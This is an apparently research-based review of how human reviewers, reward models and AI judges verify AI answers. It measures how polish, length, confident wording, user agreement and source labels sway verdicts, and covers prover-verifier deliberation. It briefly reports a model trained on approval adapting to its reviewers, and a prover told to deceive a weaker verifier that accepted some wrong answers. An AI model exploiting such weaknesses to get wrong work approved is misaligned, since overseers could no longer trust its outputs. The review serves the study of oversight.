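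People who read these explanations were 87% accurate when ChatGPT was right and 35% accurate when it was wrong. There were only two possible verdicts, so anyone who was wrong when ChatGPT was wrong had agreed with it. The false-accept rate was therefore 65%, well below the true-accept rate of 87%, so the 35% accuracy does not show inversion even though it is worse than guessing.

The same conversion works for people who never saw ChatGPT's verdict. Their agreement with it gives the result a reviewer would get by forming a view first and then accepting only the AI verdicts that matched it.

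| Evidence shown | Agreement when ChatGPT was right (T) | Agreement when ChatGPT was wrong (F) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 51% | 0.10 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 65% | 0.22 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 46% | 0.33 |

Accepting only the verdicts that readers of the explanations agreed with would have raised accuracy from 78% to about 83%. People who read the passages discriminated better but took 2.5 minutes per claim instead of one. The gap between 0.22 and 0.33 is uncertain because each group had 16 people, who differed widely.

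The readers' comments suggest why F was so high. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and so trusted ChatGPT. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they do not seem to have noticed which ones needed more care.

#### Programmers and ChatGPT

Among the early studies, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to showing reviewers favoring the worse outputs. Twelve programmers, 11 of them students, had 20 minutes to compare ChatGPT's answers with human answers from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They could run code and search the web, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly.

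The programmers failed to recognize 39% of the wrong answers. They preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one in 35% of comparisons, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong, compared with 62.5% of all the ChatGPT answers in the question set. This is only weak evidence that they favored errors, because there were just 56 comparisons and the difference amounts to about three answers out of 20. Preferring the human answer also doesn't mean rejecting ChatGPT's, because a programmer might have liked the shorter of two correct answers.

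Overall, the programmers favored the better source, rating the human answers 4.41 out of 5 for correctness and ChatGPT's 3.21. Seven of the 12 said they missed errors because the explanations seemed logical, thorough and easy to read. Six mentioned their own lack of expertise.

### Do justifications help people find errors?

An explanation might help a reviewer by exposing a bad step, or mislead one by making a bad answer look reasonable. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured which effect was larger. The participants were 19 undergraduates who had passed a screening test in which they had to judge AI solutions to math problems and find the step where each wrong one failed.

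The main experiment used 40 AI answers to MATH-500 problems, which are at about the level of a high-school math competition. Half of the answers were right and half were wrong. To include hard cases, the researchers picked the answers so that AI judges that were given only the final result had misjudged half of the right ones and half of the wrong ones.

Each student judged eight answers from the final result alone and eight others with the model's full written solution. The time limit was three minutes per answer, with a forced cut-off at four. Students could not use scratch paper, calculators, search engines or chatbots. They earned 60 to 100 yuan, depending mainly on accuracy.

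The students were 83.6% accurate without the written solutions and 80.9% accurate with them. The difference is about four judgments out of roughly 150 in each condition, which is too small to show that the solutions did harm. The solutions clearly gave these students no large benefit.

The level of accuracy matters more for inversion. When right and wrong answers are equally common, accuracy is (1 + J)/2, so the students' J was about 0.67 without the solutions and 0.62 with them, far above zero. The students could still have done much worse than average on some answers, such as the ten wrong ones that had already fooled the AI judges.

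Zhu and colleagues suggest that the students gained little because they could already check the answers themselves. The written solution helped AI judges much more when they had to give an immediate verdict, raising their accuracy from 55.0% with only the final result to 84.8%. But when the judges could reason before answering, they reached 85.0% without the solution. A justification seems to help most when the reviewer would otherwise do little checking.

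#### A balanced measure

Plain accuracy flatters a reviewer who accepts everything from a model that is usually right. To avoid this, Zhu and colleagues sort answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a reviewer judged it correctly without the justification. They then calculate how often reviewers who see the justification reach the correct verdict in each group, and average the four rates with equal weight. They call the result balanced verifiability:

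v = (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP) / 4.

Based on the reviewer's decisions without the justification, FP stands for wrong answers accepted, TN for wrong answers rejected, FN for right answers rejected and TP for right answers accepted. A reviewer who accepts everything scores 0.5. The measure is closely related to J. If T and F are calculated giving equal weight to the cases the reviewer first judged correctly and those first judged incorrectly, then v = (1 + T − F)/2, and a score below 0.5 means the gate is inverted for that balanced mix.

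The researchers applied this measure on a larger scale with AI judges in place of people. On answers from three small models, average scores on four benchmarks ranged from 0.63 to 0.78, so these gates were imperfect but did not favor the worse answers. Scores tended to be lower on answers from stronger models, mostly because the judges missed more of the errors in those answers.

Changing only the style of the justifications, with numbered steps or simpler or more formal language, did not consistently help, but adding outside information did. When a stronger model checked each factual claim and the rewritten justification marked the doubtful ones, scores on factual questions rose by 0.03 to 0.09.

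These larger results are for AI judges, and people may respond differently. Cohen's kappa between the AI judges and the students was about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Labels: a colleague or an AI

What reviewers believe about the source of an output can also change their verdict. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this with a preregistered experiment on 1,339 teachers in Greek schools.

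Each teacher saw one student exercise, a list marking each of its five answers as correct or incorrect, and a proposed score of 5 out of 10. In the harsh version, four answers were correct and the fair score was 8. In the lenient version, one answer was correct and the fair score was 2. Half the teachers read that a colleague had proposed the score, and the other half read that an AI system had.

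The teachers then entered the score they thought the work deserved. Anyone who left the 5 unchanged was 3 points away from the fair score. The average distances were:

| Proposed score | Labeled as a colleague's | Labeled as an AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

For harsh scores, the AI label left teachers further from the fair result. The raw difference was 0.20 points, or 14%. Adjusting for the teachers' subjects, counties and personal characteristics raises the estimate to 0.30 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50), which is the basis for the paper's headline result that the gap was 22% larger. For lenient scores, the difference between the labels could easily be due to chance.

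The errors that remained under both labels were much larger than the effect of the label. Even when teachers thought a colleague had proposed the score, their final scores were on average 1.4 to 1.9 points from the fair result, which they could have worked out from the list in front of them. A wrong starting score seems to have pulled their judgments toward it regardless of who they thought had proposed it.

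This experiment cannot test for inversion, because no teacher saw a correct score. Teachers may defer more to any harsh score from an AI, including correct ones. In that case T would rise along with F, and J might not change. Showing another group scores that matched the student's work would have measured T.

The reason for the effect is also unclear. Based on a statistical analysis, Goulas and colleagues attribute about 73% of it to teachers seeing the AI as more able than a colleague. Yet they also report that teachers rated human graders as more able in both versions. Teachers gave these ratings after choosing their scores, so they may have been partly justifying a decision they had already made.

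The label had a clear effect among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or were confident with technology. It had no clear effect among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science teachers or those less confident with technology. The researchers advise caution about these comparisons because some of the intervals overlap. The results give no reason to assume that people who are comfortable with technology will oversee it better.

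#### When the human label is the more trusted one

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) used both sound and flawed comments, so they could measure how well participants told them apart. They showed 505 US adults 32 comments on news articles and asked them to rate the logic of each from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as a false choice between two options or a sweeping conclusion from a few cases. Participants earned $4 and took a median of 26 minutes.

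The comments came from a dataset that people had written with AI assistance. The researchers gave each participant one of four descriptions of the source, or none:

| Stated source | Average rating of comments with fallacies |
|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

Comments without fallacies averaged 3.84, with little difference between labels. The two labels that put a human first therefore reduced the gap between sound and flawed comments from 1.2–1.4 points to about 0.5. Participants who saw these labels also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests they checked less carefully.

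Trust rose for flawed comments and hardly changed for sound ones, so participants distinguished less between the two. They still rated sound comments higher under every label, so their preference did not reverse.

The label had the opposite effect from the one in the Greek experiment. Teachers accepted more of a harsh error when they thought it came from an AI, while readers of news comments were more forgiving when they thought the writer was human. The tasks differ in many ways, including whether the reviewer was checking a score or an argument. Together, the results show that an AI label doesn't always make people more trusting or always make them more careful.

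### Expertise, time and sources

Reviewers have done best when they could check an output without relying on how it was written. The screened math students had a J of more than 0.6, while the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, most of whom lacked expert knowledge of the exam subjects, had a J of about 0.08. The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to expertise, but the pattern matches the polish theory's prediction for reviewers who can barely detect correctness.

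In one experiment by Si and colleagues, fact-checkers who read Wikipedia passages were right on 54% of the claims that ChatGPT had got wrong, compared with 35% for those who read ChatGPT's explanations. People who saw both the passages and the explanation were no more accurate overall than people who saw only the passages. Showing people ChatGPT's arguments for both sides of a claim, a setup similar to a simple debate, also didn't improve overall accuracy over the passages alone, but it did make people less likely to follow a wrong explanation.

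People who have tools for checking answers may not use them enough. Every programmer in Kabir and colleagues' study ran code from at least one answer, but they still missed 39% of the wrong answers. They had the most trouble when checking an answer meant running it in a full programming environment or reading long documentation. Whether they missed an error was not significantly related, statistically, to how familiar they were with the topic, but 12 people are too few to rule out a relation.

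Reviewers may also start relying on polish again when the material is more demanding. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had evaluators judge answers from several language models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and let well-written errors pass. They also tended to blur separate criteria, such as correctness and relevance. Hosking and colleagues saw similar blurring when they paired prompts with answers to different prompts. Crowdworkers correctly called these answers irrelevant, but were also more likely to call them factually wrong.

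Professionals can make the opposite mistake and trust AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave too little weight to AI predictions. Showing them the predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them more contextual information did.

The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent. If both rest on the same scan, agreement between them is weaker evidence than it appears. The study is good evidence against the idea that experts always defer to AI, but it doesn't establish the sign of J, because a reviewer who discounts every prediction will reject more right ones as well as more wrong ones.

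### From short tasks to professional review

Hired raters have different incentives from professionals. Crowdworkers paid by the item earn more per hour if they work quickly, and nothing happens to them if a wrong answer gets through. An engineer or doctor may face the consequences, and can often ask a colleague or put off a decision. But professionals also get tired and have other work to do. Goulas and colleagues note that time pressure, fatigue and ambiguity could make teachers rely more on an AI's score, or could prompt them to think more independently. A short survey could therefore underestimate or overestimate how well professionals review AI outputs in their daily work.

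Another difference is the high share of errors in most experiments. Half of the math answers were wrong, as were about half of the exam answers that Steyvers and colleagues used and all of the scores shown to the Greek teachers. Participants also knew that their job was to judge correctness. Someone who reviews a system that is right 98% of the time may decide that checking is pointless and stop looking closely, which would change their T and F.

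Short sessions also leave little time to learn how a particular system fails. The math students judged 17 answers, and the teachers judged only one score. After months with the same tool, a reviewer might know that its calculations are usually sound and its citations are often invented. But if most of the output was correct, the reviewer might instead get into the habit of approving it.

The outputs in these experiments are also fixed, whereas a model trained on human approval can adapt to its reviewers, as Wen and colleagues found. A gate that works on today's answers may therefore do worse on answers from a model trained to pass it.

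A closer test of professional review would mix outputs known to be right or wrong into a reviewer's ordinary cases, at a realistic error rate and over several weeks. It would need many cases, because at an error rate of 2%, 1,000 outputs contain only 20 wrong ones from which to estimate F.

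## Matched-pair tests of reward models and AI judges

Reward models and AI judges can score thousands of answers in the time a person takes to read a few, so researchers can vary style much more systematically with them than with human reviewers. In a matched-pair test, researchers change the style of the correct answer, the wrong answer or both, try to keep the content fixed, and check whether the gate still prefers the correct answer. The sign of conditional inversion is accuracy clearly below 50% when the wrong answer has the more attractive style.

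Earlier benchmarks often failed to separate style from quality. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) notes that in the math questions of RewardBench, a widely used set of answer pairs, the preferred answer often has the final result in a box, while the rejected one has it after the label "# Answer". A reward model could do well on such pairs just by recognizing the layout.

### RM-Bench

In most of the pairs in *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024), GPT-4o wrote both the correct answer and the wrong one. For 529 math problems and 228 programming problems, the researchers sampled GPT-4o repeatedly and kept one answer that passed an automatic check and one that failed. For 183 factual questions, they had GPT-4o insert an error into a correct answer, and human annotators confirmed the error. For the other 441 prompts, which concern safety, the correct choice is a refusal if the request is harmful and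 a real answer if it only sounds harmful, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. An uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answers.

GPT-4o then rewrote the answers so that each existed in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. The math answers average about 320, 500 and 720 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the three styles. Pairing every version of the correct answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per question:

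| | Wrong answer: short | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer: short | normal | hard | hard |
| Correct answer: detailed | easy | normal | hard |
| Correct answer: formatted | easy | easy | normal |

The hard score is accuracy on the three comparisons where the wrong answer is longer or better formatted. In the easy comparisons, the correct answer is longer or better formatted, and in the normal ones, both answers have the same style.

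One of the questions asks what happened to Schrödinger's cat. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence answer, which explains that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66. Under the Bradley–Terry model, its 0.18 lead over the correct answer predicts a 54% chance that a person would prefer it. That preference is slight, but a system that submits the highest-scoring answer would still submit the wrong one.

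The leading reward model in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 70.1% over all comparisons and 46.6% on the hard ones:

| Subject | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7% | 80.0% | 33.9% |
| Math | 87.6% | 65.9% | 28.4% |
| Code | 75.9% | 56.9% | 30.7% |
| Safety | 97.7% | 96.1% | 93.4% |
| Average | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |

The safety questions make the effect look weaker than it was in the other subjects. A refusal and a harmful answer are so different that style mattered little, and without the safety questions the hard score averages only 31%. In math, the model picked the wrong answer in 72% of hard pairs, far too many to be chance with 529 problems.

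The same model picked the correct math answer in 66% of pairs with matching styles, so it could detect some errors. But a difference in style usually outweighed them, as in the polish model with a heavy weight on polish. Its math accuracy over all nine comparisons was 60.6%. Across those comparisons, style favors the correct answer as often as the wrong one, so the model would still have picked the correct answer more often than not if style had been unrelated to correctness.

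Liu and colleagues list hard scores for 36 models. Of these, 26 are below 50%, and the lowest is 15.5%. A few models had the opposite bias. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 69.4% on hard pairs and 57.5% on easy ones. In math, it picked the correct answer in 44.5% of easy pairs, so it was conditionally inverted when the correct answer was longer or better formatted. The bias can also depend on the subject. InternLM2-20B-Reward scored 23.7% on hard chat pairs but 67.4% on hard math pairs, slightly above its 64.9% on easy math pairs.

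### Hard-pair scores in 2025 and 2026

The best reward models no longer show this inversion, but some new ones still do. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a family of models trained on 26 million preference pairs, selected through human checking and AI labeling. One experimental version, marked "40M" below, was also trained on discarded pairs with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. In September 2026, Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on an older public Skywork dataset (*Patterning in Practice*).

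| Reward model | Year of paper | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 2025 | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 2025 | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 2025 | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |
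| Gemma 2 9B, older Skywork data | 2026 | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |

The Gemma model's 42.4% is an average over five training runs with similar results. The training data probably explains much of the gap between the Gemma model and the Skywork-V2 models of similar size. The underlying language model matters too, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen versions of Skywork-V2 differ by 16 points despite being trained on the same 26 million pairs.

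According to Wang and colleagues, open preference datasets are a likely source of the bias. The longer answer is preferred 56–63% of the time in these datasets, and reward models amplify this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and reward.

A hard score slightly above 50% doesn't rule out inversion in math, code and chat, because the safety questions raise the average. A model that gets 93% of the hard safety pairs right needs a total of about 61% to average 50% on the other three subjects. The smallest Skywork-V2 model, at 54.8%, may therefore prefer wrong answers in most of its hard pairs outside safety.

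#### When reward models penalize length

Attempts to remove a preference for long answers can go too far. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on grade-school math problems. They paired a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct answer of about 171 words, and then with a padded version of the correct answer that averaged 477 words. The table gives the share of pairs in which each model preferred the correct answer:

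| Reward model | Ordinary correct answer | Padded correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The DeBERTa model performed at chance when the answers were similar in length, so its 83.7% reflects a bias toward long answers, not skill at math. The four newer models did worse when the correct answer was long. None of them fell below 50%, so this test shows a bias against length but not inversion.

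Some preference for length is also reasonable. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that scores rise with length when the extra words carry real information, and that the link between length and reward flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens. A short version of a math solution may leave out steps a reader needs, so it is not an error for a gate to score the full version of a *correct* solution higher.

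### Expressed confidence

An answer can also look better because it sounds sure. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 96% of the time when it was introduced with "I am certain it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 4% with "I'm not sure, maybe it's". The paper also found that the human preference data developers use for training is biased against hedging, so reward models could learn the same bias.

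*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models by adding a line with a confidence score to answers from RewardBench. High scores were random whole numbers from 7 to 10, and low scores were random whole numbers from 0 to 3. When two copies of an answer differed only in this line, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, whether RewardBench marks the answer as better or worse.

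Comparing two copies of one answer isolates the effect of stated confidence, but it can't show whether a reward model favors the worse answer, because both copies are equally right or wrong. Leng and colleagues therefore also gave the better of two answers a low confidence score and the worse one a high score. The reward models picked the worse answer much more often than they had without the scores.

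Fein and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 with more natural wording. They started the correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and paired it with a wrong answer that had no hedge. Their questions came from four sets: grade-school math (GSM8K), academic subjects (MMLU), factual questions with plausible wrong options (PlausibleQA) and a mixture of reasoning tasks (BigBench). The reward models preferred the hedged correct answer in these shares of pairs:

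| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 32.0% | 46.0% | 40.1% | 42.3% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4% | 30.9% | 24.4% | 31.7% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 47.1% | 55.6% | 62.8% | 46.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 35.1% | 56.8% | 77.7% | 38.6% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | 26.5% | 46.3% | 66.8% | 43.0% |

Fifteen of the 20 figures are below 50%. The last row is the most informative because that model scored 86.5% on RM-Bench's hard pairs. In this test, adding the hedge lowered its accuracy by an average of 27.1 points, to 45.7%. Its training had made it resistant to length and formatting but not to confident wording, so a developer needs to test each kind of polish separately.

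The model also failed to reward appropriate caution. Given two versions of the same wrong answer to a math problem, it preferred the hedged version only 0.7% of the time, even though the hedge warns the reader that the answer may be wrong.

Some reward models link confidence to correctness somewhat. Fein and colleagues recorded whether each model ranked the correct answer first, and then which confidence label (low, medium or high) it preferred on that answer. The correlation between the two was 0.35 for Skywork-V2-Llama-8B and 0.27 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, but almost zero for DeBERTa.

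In all of these tests, the researchers added the confident or cautious wording. If a language model hedges mainly when it is likely to be wrong, a gate that prefers direct answers will often favor the better answer. Steyvers and colleagues found a similar effect in people, who judged answers more accurately when the wording matched the model's internal confidence.

### Agreement with the user and familiar wording

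A gate may also favor a wrong answer because it repeats what the user already believes. Fein and colleagues added a wrong user suggestion to questions on which a reward model had ranked the correct answer first. The share of questions on which the model then favored the user's wrong answer ranged from 24% for Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B to 63% for DeBERTa, with AllenAI-Llama-8B at 58%. DeBERTa and AllenAI-Llama-8B were therefore conditionally inverted on these questions. DeBERTa's result is harder to interpret because the model was close to guessing on many tasks and favored correct suggestions only 60% of the time. AllenAI-Llama-8B favored correct suggestions 99.6% of the time, so its preferences seem to have followed the user's suggestions.

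*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) measured the same tendency by sampling, for each prompt containing a user's mistaken view, 64 answers that agreed with the view and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On the rest, corrections scored at least as well, even though the researchers had chosen prompts that invite agreement.

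Reward models also respond to wording typical of particular language models. Fein and colleagues calculated the probability that each of ten language models assigned to 4,800 answers. To separate each model's own style from text that is likely under any model, they compared its probabilities with the median of the others, then correlated the result with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in reward rankings, but some reached 0.2 to 0.4. Some were positive and some negative, so a language model's typical style can raise or lower an answer's reward.

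This could distort a gate that chooses between answers from different models. It is not evidence of inversion, because the calculation did not account for whether the answers were correct.

### JudgeBench

A gate can also prefer wrong answers because the subject matter is too difficult for it. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) tested this with 350 pairs of answers that were not designed to set style against correctness. They sampled several GPT-4o answers to each difficult question and kept the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. Using the same model for both answers kept their styles similar. The pairs cover knowledge (154), reasoning (98), math (56) and coding (42).

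An AI judge sees each pair twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time. If it picks a different answer each time, Tan and colleagues count the pair as wrong. A judge that guessed independently each time and never declared a tie would be right both times on only 25% of pairs. Claude 3 Haiku's score of 33.1%, though below 50%, is therefore no evidence that it preferred wrong answers. Showing such a preference would require knowing how often it picked the wrong answer in both orders.

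Reward models score each answer separately, so order doesn't affect them and guessing gives 50%.

| Gate | Type | JudgeBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | AI judge | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o | AI judge | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AI judge | 64.3% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | AI judge | 80.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Reward model | 64.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 78.6% |
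| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | Reward model | 81.7% |

For the last two models, *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports unweighted averages of the four subject scores, 80.0% and 83.4%. The table weights each subject by its number of pairs, as Tan and colleagues do. In March 2026, *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* still put top reward models at about 64%, but the Skywork-V2 models had passed that level in 2025.

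The five reward models that Tan and colleagues tested scored 59–64% overall. Four of them got exactly half of the coding pairs right, so they performed at chance on code rather than favoring the worse outputs.

The AI judges in the table are old by the standards of late 2026. Current frontier models would probably score higher on the same pairs, but they also have to judge answers from stronger models, which can be harder. When Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, all five judges they compared scored lower. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from 64.3% on GPT-4o's answers to 44.8% on its own. Contradictory verdicts count as errors here too, so the 44.8% may only mean that its verdicts were often inconsistent.

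Models were usually about as accurate at judging the pairs as at solving the questions themselves. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception in coding, where it solved 88.1% of the problems but judged only 64.3% of the pairs correctly.

### How often style and correctness conflict

Liu and colleagues rewrote the answers to create the differences in style, so RM-Bench's hard scores don't show how often such pairs would reach a gate in use. The original answers' lengths suggest that this conflict between style and correctness was not typical of GPT-4o's own output. Its formatted math answers averaged 720 tokens whether they were right or wrong. Its code answers averaged 664 tokens when correct and 658 when wrong. Individual pairs may have differed more, and the data cover only questions on which GPT-4o gave both a correct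 and a wrong answer. Still, pairs of formatted answers are closer to what a gate would have received, and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored above 50% on pairs with matching styles in every subject.

Its scores also allow a rough estimate of how common the conflict would have to be for the model to prefer wrong answers overall:

| Subject | Share of hard pairs needed if the rest are easy | Share needed if the rest have matching styles |
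|---|---|---|
| Math | 64% | 42% |
| Code | 57% | 26% |

The lower thresholds could be reached, especially for code. But they are based on differences in style as large as those in RM-Bench, where the short math answers are less than half as long as the formatted ones. In the programming tests by Stroebl and colleagues, the correct programs were more polished than the incorrect ones, which would make hard pairs less common than easy ones.

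A gate's accuracy on fixed pairs also poorly predicts what happens when a model trains against it. *R-Align* (2026) trained a language model with each of two AI judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had similar accuracy on three pair benchmarks. Rewards rose steadily in both cases, but the average performance of the model trained with RRM-32B collapsed across general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks.

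## Tests of verifiers on naturally produced answers

Matched pairs show what can sway a gate, but a verifier in use has to judge whatever answers a model produces. In most tests on such answers, the verifiers were lenient. The result closest to full inversion comes from prover–verifier deliberation, the system described at the start, in which one model defends an answer and another challenges it.

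### How prover–verifier deliberation works

Sedoc and colleagues published the system in May 2026. Its two models, the prover and the verifier, get no special training. They work through a multiple-choice question as follows:

1. The prover picks an option. It writes one sentence saying why the option is right, three to five sub-claims that a reader could check separately, and a short paragraph of reasoning.
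2. The verifier reads this material, but not the prover's private reasoning, and returns a verdict. "Accept" and "reject" end the exchange. "Challenge" picks out the weakest sub-claim and asks a question about it.
3. After a challenge, the prover defends the sub-claim and may switch to another option. The verifier then gives a new verdict.
4. If the verifier has still not accepted by its twelfth turn, the answer counts as rejected.

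An accepted answer counts as high-confidence only if the prover never switched options, because a switch suggests that the prover was unsure.

One of the published examples is a question about how to design a test kit for an outbreak of a retrovirus, a virus whose genes are made of RNA. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the option of sequencing a DNA copy of the RNA and then building a real-time PCR test. One of its sub-claims was that RNA must be copied into DNA before sequencing. Claude Haiku 4.5 challenged this because some modern machines read RNA directly. Sonnet conceded the point but argued that copying is the standard method for clinical tests. Haiku accepted this, and the answer was correct.

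"Unchanged" therefore means only that the chosen option stayed the same. Sonnet had replaced one of its claims with a weaker one, and the answer still counted as high-confidence.

The standard instructions tell the verifier to accept reasoning that is logically sound and internally consistent. The verifier has no reference answer, so a coherent argument from a false premise can pass unless the verifier detects the error.

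### Results on GPQA Diamond

The system worked well on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. With Sonnet as prover and Haiku as verifier, it accepted 77% of answers unchanged. Of these, 84.2% were correct, compared with 52.2% of the rest, a gap of +32 points. In another run with the same models, Haiku accepted only 54.5% of answers, and the gap was +42.4 points.

A simpler filter did about as well. The researchers had Sonnet answer each question eight times and kept an answer only when all eight samples agreed. This kept answers to 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were correct. Deliberation uses fewer model calls, about three per question, and catches partly different errors. When its verifier was instructed to challenge by default, deliberation turned down 8 of the 12 questions on which all eight samples agreed on a wrong answer.

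The other two pairs also had positive gaps. GPT-5.4 with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini as verifier had a gap of +34.8 points, partly because the verifier was strict. In chemistry, it accepted only 15 of 93 answers. All 15 were correct, but so were 42 of the other 78. Gemini 3.1 Pro with the smaller Flash-Lite had a gap of +6.6 points, and its interval includes zero.

In a follow-up published in September 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested whether Haiku could resist deliberate deception on the same questions. They gave Sonnet the correct answer and instructed it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers. When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defense, Haiku accepted 18, a difference that chance could explain. Haiku accepted Sonnet's honest mistakes more often (7 of 47), though these came from questions that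 Sonnet found hard.

### The reversal on Humanity's Last Exam

The same two models produced the −7.1-point gap described earlier on Humanity's Last Exam. Over 513 multiple-choice questions, 15.2% of the answers that Haiku accepted unchanged were correct, compared with 22.3% of the rest.

Part of that gap comes from counting answers after revision. Answers accepted unchanged are all initial answers, but the rest include some that Sonnet corrected under questioning. Comparing only initial answers gives these counts:

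| Sonnet's initial answer | Accepted unchanged | All other outcomes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 24 | 72 | 96 |
| Wrong | 134 | 283 | 417 |
| All | 158 | 355 | 513 |

Before revision, 72 of the 355 other answers (20.3%) were right, so the gap on initial answers is −5.1 points. Revision raised the number of right answers to 79, which accounts for the remaining two points. Haiku's challenges seem to have helped Sonnet fix some errors, which makes the gate look worse.

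J is −0.07 from these counts. If Haiku's acceptances had been unrelated to correctness, it would have accepted about 30 of the right answers instead of 24. The case for inversion therefore depends on about six answers, and chance alone would produce a difference this large roughly one time in six. Zhang and colleagues give a 95% interval of −13.9 to +0.1 points for the reported gap, which just includes zero. Errors in the exam's answer key add some uncertainty.

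The evidence that the gate was useless is much stronger. Even at the favorable end of a 95% interval calculated from these counts, J would be only about 0.03. Of the 158 answers the system marked as high-confidence, 134 were wrong.

The published counts allow the same correction for the other pairs:

| Benchmark | Prover and verifier | Right answers accepted (T) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | J | Reported gap | Gap on initial answers |
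|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 101 of 151 | 7 of 47 | 0.52 | +42.4 | +38.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 83 of 153 | 2 of 45 | 0.50 | +34.8 | +35.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 109 of 190 | 3 of 8 | 0.20 | +6.6 | +3.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 24 of 96 | 134 of 417 | −0.07 | −7.1 | −5.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 158 of 215 | 110 of 298 | 0.37 | +27.9 | +35.7 |

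Revision can widen or narrow the reported gap. GPT-5.5 ended with 19 more right answers than it started with, so the reported gap understates how well Gemini 3.1 Pro separated GPT-5.5's right initial answers from its wrong ones. On GPQA Diamond, Sonnet ended with four fewer right answers than it started with, which made the gap look larger.

These rates describe the whole exchange, not the verifier alone. If the prover abandons a right answer under questioning, that lowers T even if the verifier would have accepted the answer.

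### Why Haiku might favor wrong answers

Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged answers on topics where it had some knowledge and accepted answers on topics where it had none, because it had no basis for an objection. Sonnet was most likely to be wrong on the topics where Haiku had no knowledge. This is a version of the mixed-difficulty effect, in which a gate is most lenient where the model producing the answers is weakest.

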